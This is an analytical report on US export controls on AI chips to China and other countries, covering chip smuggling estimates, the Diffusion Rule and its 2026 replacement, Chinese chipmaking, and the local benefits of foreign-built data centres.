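The October 2022 rules barred companies from selling AI chips above a set performance level to China without a licence. Nvidia then designed slower chips just inside the limits. A year later the Commerce Department barred those too, and Nvidia brought out the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better at running a model than at training one. China legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

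The rules also cover chipmaking machines and the help that American citizens and permanent residents may give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The United States had already begun urging the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. These machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost over $100 million each. AI Frontiers estimates that SMIC would have received its first one in 2019 without that pressure.

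The United States depends on its allies to control AI chips because American companies don't make everything China would need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls similar to the American ones in 2023, and Taiwan and South Korea enforce the rules with some loopholes. Through one loophole, a shell company working with Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers still counted the shell company as a bigger source of chips for Huawei than China's own factories.

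### Washington loosens, Beijing tightens

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, after China had bought almost $18 billion worth. The department reversed the decision in July, but by then the Chinese government had its own objections and restricted H20 imports.

The H200 was a much bigger concession, since it calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show that sales to China won't delay any American order or exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test each shipment of chips, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote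 access to them. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Citing three unnamed people, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals. But according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China.

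By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce the country's dependence on American technology. That month officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies were to use them for training and give Chinese chips priority for running models. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up the goal of self-sufficiency. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under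 case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

In November two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The two reports are hard to reconcile, because at $25,000 or more per chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high or most of those chips did not count as sales that quarter.

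China's government has refused foreign AI chips that its own companies want, much as Brazil's government blocked local firms from licensing Microsoft's operating system in 1987. Beijing has been more flexible, since it lets some of its strongest AI companies have some of the chips.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's compute differ mostly because they count different things. Many are expressed in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024.

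| What the estimate counts | Size | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies had bought legally or from Chinese makers by the end of 2025 | | Just over 5 per cent |
| Chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | About 3 per cent |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | | About 10 per cent |
| All compute that Chinese users can reach, including rented chips abroad | 2.8 million H100 equivalents | About 14 per cent |

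The top figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which also reports that the Chinese share has been falling. The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 10 per cent figure, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the American share at 72 per cent. The broadest estimate is from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The 14 per cent figure is that estimate divided by 20 million, the world total ChinaTalk cites. Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026, when a new American rule began to limit it.

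Prices suggest that China has a real shortage of AI chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Orders that large suggest that supply, and not only money, limits what these companies can buy. Still, China might have bought less than the United States even without controls, because its AI companies are poorer. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

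### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers still bring some restricted chips into China. CNAS (2025) estimated that they brought in about 140,000 during 2024, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute through 2025 totalled 660,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

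Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first adds up the chips that have allegedly left legitimate supply chains, discounts the weaker allegations and allows for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's unofficial market by how much each one sells. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI thinks this share is probably about 25 per cent but could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and a share of 10 per cent would imply eight times as much smuggling as a share of 80 per cent.

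The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90 per cent of that. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. They explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived. No court has yet tested these accusations.

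The other case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI uses, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has shown publicly that they went to China, so Epoch AI's estimate of the number that did goes as low as zero.

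The US government has confirmed less than this. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports a joint statement in which the two departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not say that any had. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Democrats in the House of Representatives are asking whether officials mishandled the case.

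Other evidence doesn't depend on either company. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling, though two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, concluded from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had probably obtained restricted Nvidia chips directly. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that some of the Chinese universities that procured Nvidia chips were on the American blacklist.

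The evidence makes large-scale smuggling very likely but doesn't establish its exact size. Smuggled chips are also expensive, with resale prices that can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged.

### Chinese chips and tools

Huawei designs the most important Chinese AI chips, and SMIC makes them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would produce only 200,000 that year. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that many had defects and that they were spread across many AI developers, which made large training runs harder.

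Huawei's output has probably grown since, but so has Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's leading maker of this memory, can't buy EUV machines either, so Huawei has relied on memory it bought or smuggled from abroad.

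Yet Chinese chips are winning the Chinese market, where Nvidia had a share of about 90 per cent before the controls. In August 2026 James judged that the H200 had come too late because home-made chips had already taken over. Huawei has only a tiny share of world output, but Nvidia is largely absent from China, so a Chinese chipmaker can lead there while producing very little by American standards.

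China is furthest behind in chipmaking machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government-backed team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Without export controls, SMIC would have had its first Dutch EUV machine in 2019, so even if the project succeeds by one of those dates, the delay will be nine to eleven years. The engineers' role resembles that of Samuel Slater, who brought his knowledge of British cotton machinery to American mills. A ban on exporting machines doesn't stop the people who know how they work from leaving.

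### How far behind are the models?

The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed until early 2025 and has shown no clear trend since. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was about four months of progress in 2026. EconoTimes reported that US senators cited estimates of six to nine months in a letter of 12 November 2026.

A gap of months may seem to prove that the chip controls failed, but a large shortage of compute can produce a gap that short. The formula in the last section gives the delay for a country that pays more than others for the same result. Treat a shortage of compute as a higher cost, and suppose that the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China (72 per cent of the world's total against 10). If costs fall 13-fold a year, the expected delay is

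12 × ln 7.2 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 9 months

If costs fall only threefold a year, an estimate for better algorithms alone, the delay would be about 22 months. The measured gaps are closer to the shorter figure or below it, probably because Chinese developers also learn from published research and distillation. This is only a rough check, since national totals are a poor guide to how much compute went into any one model. But it suggests that chip controls can't create a lead of many years in models, however well officials enforce them.

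### The case that the controls work

The best evidence that the controls have constrained Chinese AI comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access for outside developers, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that the shortage could slow AI adoption in China.

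These complaints are as much about serving users as about training, and benchmark scores don't measure how many users a company can serve. As an invented example, suppose that training a model takes 20,000 chips for three months and that each chip can then serve 1,000 users. A company with 50,000 chips and a rival with 500,000 can both train the model, but the smaller company can serve at most 50 million people and the larger one 500 million. The larger company can also run far more experiments for its next model. The difference in chips matters more as people use AI agents, which need much more computing per task than chatbots.

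Defenders of the controls can also point to China's difficulty selling AI infrastructure abroad. AI Frontiers found that Chinese companies had built almost no AI data centres outside China by mid-2025. The one announced deal, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, ended when the Malaysian government retracted it.

Press reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies had built and run badly. The controls may have contributed to this by persuading officials that every region needed AI chips. So some of the shortage at companies like DeepSeek comes from other organisations holding chips they don't use, which China could fix without Nvidia's help.

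### The case that the controls backfire

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed over three years of escalating restrictions. They suspect the controls contributed by forcing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient technology and then give it away. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models had under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. They add that Beijing has discouraged its own AI companies from buying the better H200 chip, which a country desperate for compute would not do. Export controls also cannot affect the areas where China leads, such as rare earths, batteries and power generation.

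The usage figures show that Chinese models are good and cheap, and that developers want them. They don't show that Chinese models have caught up at the frontier, since developers use OpenRouter partly to find low prices. The narrowing gap is also weak evidence of how Chinese companies would have done under strict controls, because while it narrowed they were buying downgraded Nvidia chips by the hundred thousand, smuggling others and renting more abroad.

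China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the claim about self-sufficiency has to be judged over a longer period. In 2014 China set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. The following year's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for the country to make most of its own chips by 2025, but China missed that target by a wide margin. It set up a second fund with 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third with 344 billion in 2024.

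The controls did not create China's policy of developing its own chips, though they may have enlarged it. Their effect on chip customers was clearer. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies could ignore the government's wishes and buy Nvidia's chips, which were better. When that supply became unreliable, the companies had their own reason to help Huawei improve. The controls thus helped Chinese chipmakers in the way that Napoleon's blockade helped French cotton spinners.

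If the controls mainly held China back, its chip output should stay small relative to Nvidia's, its companies should keep paying high prices for foreign chips, and the gap between Chinese and American models should widen as American data centres grow. If the controls mainly spurred China to make faster progress, its chip output should be catching up with Nvidia's, its demand for foreign chips should be falling, and the gap between models should be closing.

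| | What defenders would expect | What critics would expect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip output | Stays far below Nvidia's | Catches up | Huawei under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 |
| Demand for American chips in China | Stays strong | Fades | Strong among companies, limited by Beijing |
| Model gap | Widens | Closes | Narrowed until early 2025, with no clear trend since |
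| Chinese chips abroad | Few | Growing | Almost none by mid-2025 |

The defenders have the better case on chips. On models neither side's prediction has come true.

### Comparison with earlier controls

The earlier cases would lead one to expect this mixed result, because chipmaking machines, chips and models differ in how easily a buyer can replace them. The machines have very few suppliers and are extremely hard to copy, so the delay in obtaining them is long, especially since Dutch and Japanese controls made it harder for China to buy the less advanced ones elsewhere.

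AI chips are hard to make but easy to move. Traders can resell them, and a company in Shanghai can rent chips located in Malaysia. The controls therefore work more like a high tax than a ban. They raise the cost of compute and reduce how much of it Chinese companies can use. Models are the easiest to replace, and controls on them cause a delay of months at most.

The 2007 rule led Chinese firms to do more research when they lost access to American goods, and Chinese AI companies have likewise put great effort into doing more with fewer chips. But the chip controls apply to the whole country, so nobody has been able to compare these companies with similar ones that kept their access, as Liu and colleagues did for the 2007 rule. How far behind Chinese AI would be today without controls is therefore a matter of judgement. Chinese companies would almost certainly have more compute, and probably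 somewhat better models.

Lifting a control may not undo its effects. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government turned most of the chips away. The longer Chinese companies write their software for Huawei's chips, the harder it becomes for Nvidia to win them back.

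## How have rules on which countries get AI chips worked?

A ban on selling chips to China doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them in Malaysia, or a trader there from reselling them. The United States has therefore tried twice to regulate AI chip exports to other countries. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and the rule that replaced it took effect only on 19 November 2026, so there is almost no evidence yet of how either rule affected the flow of chips. There is more evidence of how governments and companies reacted, which matters because unhappy buyers may eventually look for other suppliers.

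### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes as sorting countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could buy as many chips as they liked. Arms-embargoed countries such as China, Russia and Iran had almost no chance of getting a licence. Every other country was in the middle tier, so India, Israel, Switzerland and even NATO members such as Poland and the Baltic states had the same status as Yemen. CSIS suspects that American officials doubted whether some friendly governments could prevent resale.

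Each middle-tier country could import up to 49,901 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 needed no licence and didn't count towards the limit. A local company could apply for a larger allowance, rising to about 320,000, if it met strict security requirements and reduced its dependence on Chinese suppliers.

American cloud companies could get a general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in top-tier countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's entire ordinary allowance.

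The limits were meant to leave fewer spare chips that could end up in China. According to CSIS, they were also meant to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at models that took 10²⁶ calculations to train. The second aim looks doubtful. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 50,000 of them run at a third of their top speed, a training run of that size takes

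10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks

So a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have trained such a model. The limit would have mattered more as the frontier advanced. According to CSIS, 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The allowance would have provided the same amount of computing power, but that would have become a smaller share of what everyone else had. It is already only 0.25% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk cites as the world total.

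The rule also covered the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), developers would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, with exceptions for approved companies sending them to top-tier countries. The control didn't apply to open weights. CSIS warned that this would push middle-tier countries towards open models, many of which are Chinese.

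### Why the United States dropped it

Oracle, an American cloud company, led the public opposition. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 per cent limit. Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS cites forecasts that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027.

Defenders of the rule could argue that few middle-tier countries were ever going to build frontier models. CSIS answers that telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" is quite different from telling it "you are not allowed to try", which is a fair point about resentment. But the defenders had a good case on Malaysia, where ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was on course to lease 628 megawatts by 2027. Part of the boom there came from the demand that the rule was supposed to cut off.

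In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime companies were unsure which older restrictions still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). One such restriction, from November 2023, required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS did not confirm that this restriction was still in force until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

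A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy chips but not to rent them from another company there. This gap was official policy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), because BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export.

### The rule of November 2026

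The new rule restricts compute rental by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

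"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H200 has more memory but calculates at the same speed, so the figure is the same. For newer chips, CSIS's conversion rates give much smaller numbers.

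| Nvidia chip | Score per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

The threshold of 760 chips is low for a commercial data centre. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 760 chips need only about one megawatt, while ByteDance alone was expecting hundreds of megawatts. But 760 chips aren't negligible for training. SK Telecom's consortium trained A.X K1 in 73 days on up to 1,536 H200s, so half as many could do the same work in about five months.

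Data centres networked to share work count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a customer can't get around the threshold by dividing a job between them. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. These chips would be useful for answering users' questions, which is easy to split up, but much less useful for a large training run. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

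The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. This exception could be awkward to police, because a company like ByteDance has both a recommender system and its own AI models, and the same chips can run either. An operator would have to know what its customer was using them for.

Data centres that already sell significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

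Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, unless the buyer is American. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, cites a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already had such a requirement, and the new rule keeps it. The requirement does not apply to India, Poland or Switzerland, which the Diffusion Rule would have capped. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions.

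The new rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The Diffusion Rule limited how many chips a country could have, whereas the new rule depends mainly on who uses them. This fits the problem better, because a chip in Warsaw that serves Polish hospitals does not help China. But it relies on data-centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

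### Who needs a licence and who doesn't

The licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, the supplier only has to report the sale. If a Malaysian, a Japanese and an American company each wanted 5,000 chips for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, only the American company wouldn't need a licence.

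The American exemption will probably favour foreign-owned data centres over locally owned ones, though this is an inference and no one has measured the effect. Banks lend more readily to a project that is sure of getting its chips, and customers prefer a supplier that can expand without waiting for permission. Brazil once reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian firms. The exemption could have roughly the opposite effect, giving American firms an advantage in Brazil's market for AI computing.

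The exemption has a plausible security reason. American courts can reach the executives and assets of a company based in the United States, and the reports would help officials trace the chips. American companies also still can't rent significant compute to Chinese customers, because the data-centre control applies to them. But an American headquarters doesn't guarantee that chips are secure, since the accused in the largest alleged smuggling case worked for Supermicro, an American company. Exempting operators of any nationality that accepted inspections might protect the chips about as well without putting local firms at a disadvantage. The Diffusion Rule moved in that direction with its special allowances for local companies, though qualifying for them was expensive.

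### First reactions in Malaysia

Malaysia has the most at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent (123.5 billion ringgit) of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become choosier, and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of the contracted future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". SemiAnalysis has counted 12.58 billion dollars of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

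These are early figures, and some of that business may only be waiting for a licence or another customer. The former manager also said that operators often reserve far more electricity than they need, to lock in the price, so some of the capacity might never have been used anyway.

The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. On 12 November, days before the rule came out, it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats services to third parties. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation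 over missing chips, and six related companies. Malaysia told its data centres not to serve any of them.

### "They build it; it's yours"

While restricting some sales, the United States is promoting others. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI exports programme, which is meant to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. By the end of June 2026 the International Trade Administration had received 78 applications to the programme.

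White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios presented the American offer at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 as a way for countries to gain "meaningful AI sovereignty". He summarized it as "They build it; it's yours" (Muhaj and Kennedy, 2026, *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*).

American export rules continue to apply to AI chips after they are sold, even if the buyer owns the building and the machines and keeps its data at home. Suppose an Indonesian state company buys 5,000 H200s and wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Chinese company Alibaba. It needs an American licence, although it owns the chips. So would a company that bought the chips second-hand, since the rule covers later transfers and changes of use by anyone who has them. The Indonesian company would also need a licence for its next order. Its ownership is limited, somewhat like that of the oil-producing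 states whose contracts in the 1970s gave them more control on paper than in practice.

Muhaj and Kennedy, who support exporting widely, suggest that the United States keep control of the most sensitive parts, such as advanced compute and core models, and let local telecoms and software companies do the rest. That would give local firms a chance to learn, but their countries would have less sovereignty than Kratsios promised.

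### Control, diffusion and leverage

A month before the Diffusion Rule came out, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described three strategies that people in Washington and the industry were arguing for.

Supporters of control wanted to keep the best AI within a small group of allies. They expected AI to shift the balance of power between states within a few years, and they worried that a host government could steal a model's weights or seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some also argued that a race between four or five countries would allow less caution than a race between two.

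Supporters of diffusion wanted to sell widely and quickly. Customers who build their systems on one country's cloud find it expensive to switch, so the first seller has a lasting advantage. Supporters argued that if the United States refused to sell, others would take the market, as European satellite makers may have done after 1999. They included many technology companies that stood to gain from sales, and analysts who expected AI to advance more gradually.

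The middle course, leverage, was to sell AI in return for concessions. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, accepted such terms when Microsoft invested in it in 2024, agreeing to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion was about how soon China could supply other countries. Winter-Levy thought China was unlikely to export many AI chips while it was short of them itself, which has been true so far. That is a reason to control chips for now. Chinese open-weight models, however, are already available everywhere, which is a reason to favour diffusion of models.

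American policy since then has combined all three strategies. The Diffusion Rule relied mainly on control, the exports programme relies mainly on diffusion, and the November rule threatens penalties to get host countries to police Chinese customers.

### When does leverage last?

The most formal argument for selling to a potential opponent is Becko and O'Connor's finding that a country expecting a conflict gains leverage by trading in peacetime. But the finding is theoretical and depends on the other side still needing the goods when the conflict comes. The buyer may also foresee this and avoid becoming dependent. China's government has turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington approved, partly to avoid depending on American technology.

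Buyers who aren't potential opponents also have to decide whether to hedge, which means paying for an alternative in case the supplier cuts them off. In a simple case, hedging is worthwhile if

p × R > h

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, R is how much the alternative would reduce the loss, and h is what it costs each year to keep the alternative ready. Suppose that a cut-off would cost a government 500 million dollars, and that for 10 million a year it could keep a substitute that would halve the loss. With R at 250 million, hedging pays once the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 4 per cent. After the government has hedged, the supplier can threaten it with a loss of only 250 million.

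Carrying out a threat can therefore weaken the next one, because it raises p for every customer who is watching, not only the one who loses access. Muhaj and Kennedy argue similarly that governments won't rely on a supplier for critical systems if its terms keep changing. They offer no measurements, but their reasoning is sound, and the American rules have changed a lot. Within two years, a Malaysian company planning a data centre faced a national limit on chips, then its withdrawal, then a licence requirement.

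How easily a buyer can protect itself against losing American supply depends on the product. A government worried about losing a hosted model can easily download an open one and run it on its own machines. The United States therefore probably has little leverage over ordinary users of models, although it has more over users who need the very best. Chips have no comparable substitute. Huawei has few to spare for export, so paying to keep Chinese chips in reserve would achieve little. This probably explains why Malaysia is cooperating. Even so, American leverage over chip buyers applies mostly to future orders, since the chips a country already has will keep working.

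CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might respond to the Diffusion Rule by jointly building their own good-enough AI technology, which it called a "Third Way". The national AI projects that CNAS counted could be the start of this, but they have several motives. South Korea, for example, paid for its own model even though it was in the top tier. It trained the model on Nvidia chips, so it reduced its dependence on American models but not on American hardware.

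## Do foreign-built AI data centres raise local capability?

Many AI chips sold abroad go into data centres that foreign companies build, own or run, and host governments often promote the data centres as the start of a national AI industry. The little evidence available suggests that local workers learn construction, electrical work and data-centre operation from these projects. Host countries probably gain more when their own researchers and companies can use the chips, but few agreements guarantee this access.

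### Where the money goes

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, will have 1 gigawatt of capacity and cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025) estimates how global spending on AI data centres divides between chips, power equipment and construction. The table applies those shares to the $30 billion, and its local shares are assumptions.

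| Item | Share of budget | Cost | Assumed local share | Spent locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | 60 per cent | $18 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Power supply, cooling and electrical equipment | 25 per cent | $7.5 billion | 20 per cent | $1.5 billion |
| Land, materials and construction | 15 per cent | $4.5 billion | 70 per cent | $3.2 billion |
| Total | 100 per cent | $30 billion | | $4.7 billion |

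On these assumptions, about 16 per cent of the money stays in the country, most of it as a one-off payment to builders. Once the site opens, its main local purchase is electricity. A site drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $525 million at 6 cents each. If the chips last five years, replacing them costs another $3.6 billion a year, nearly all of it spent abroad.

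The usual test for an enclave, local purchases per worker, can mislead here. If the site has 1,000 permanent staff, it buys more than $500,000 of local inputs per worker, about ten times as much as the better of the two hypothetical factories described earlier. But almost all of that is electricity, and a power company learns little by selling more of it. The purchases could still help other industries, as Hirschman's brewery helps the sauce maker, if a large, steady customer makes a new power station worth building. They could also raise prices for everyone else if supply doesn't keep pace. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

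### Who works there, and who decides

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, which its legislature's audit commission studied in 2024. It found that a typical building of 250,000 square feet needed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it was running, half of them contractors. So even an estimate of 1,000 permanent jobs at Stargate UAE may be too high, and at that number each job would cost $30 million to create.

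The permanent jobs are fairly skilled. Technicians replace failed servers, and engineers keep the cooling, power and networks running. A bank or hospital with its own computers could hire these people, so knowledge can reach local firms this way. However, the people who know how to train a frontier model can work from San Francisco, so local staff don't pick up their tacit knowledge by working beside them, as a mechanic in a car joint venture could. In the UAE, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, some of the staff who quit will also leave the country.

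Local managers usually have little control over what the chips are used for, because customers choose the workloads. For American chips, the US government also limits who those customers can be.

### The United Arab Emirates

When the UAE and US governments announced the campus in May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, would build it and that American companies would operate the data centres. The computing power would be reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. This clause sets capacity aside mainly for foreign firms, whereas in many countries such a clause would do so for local users.

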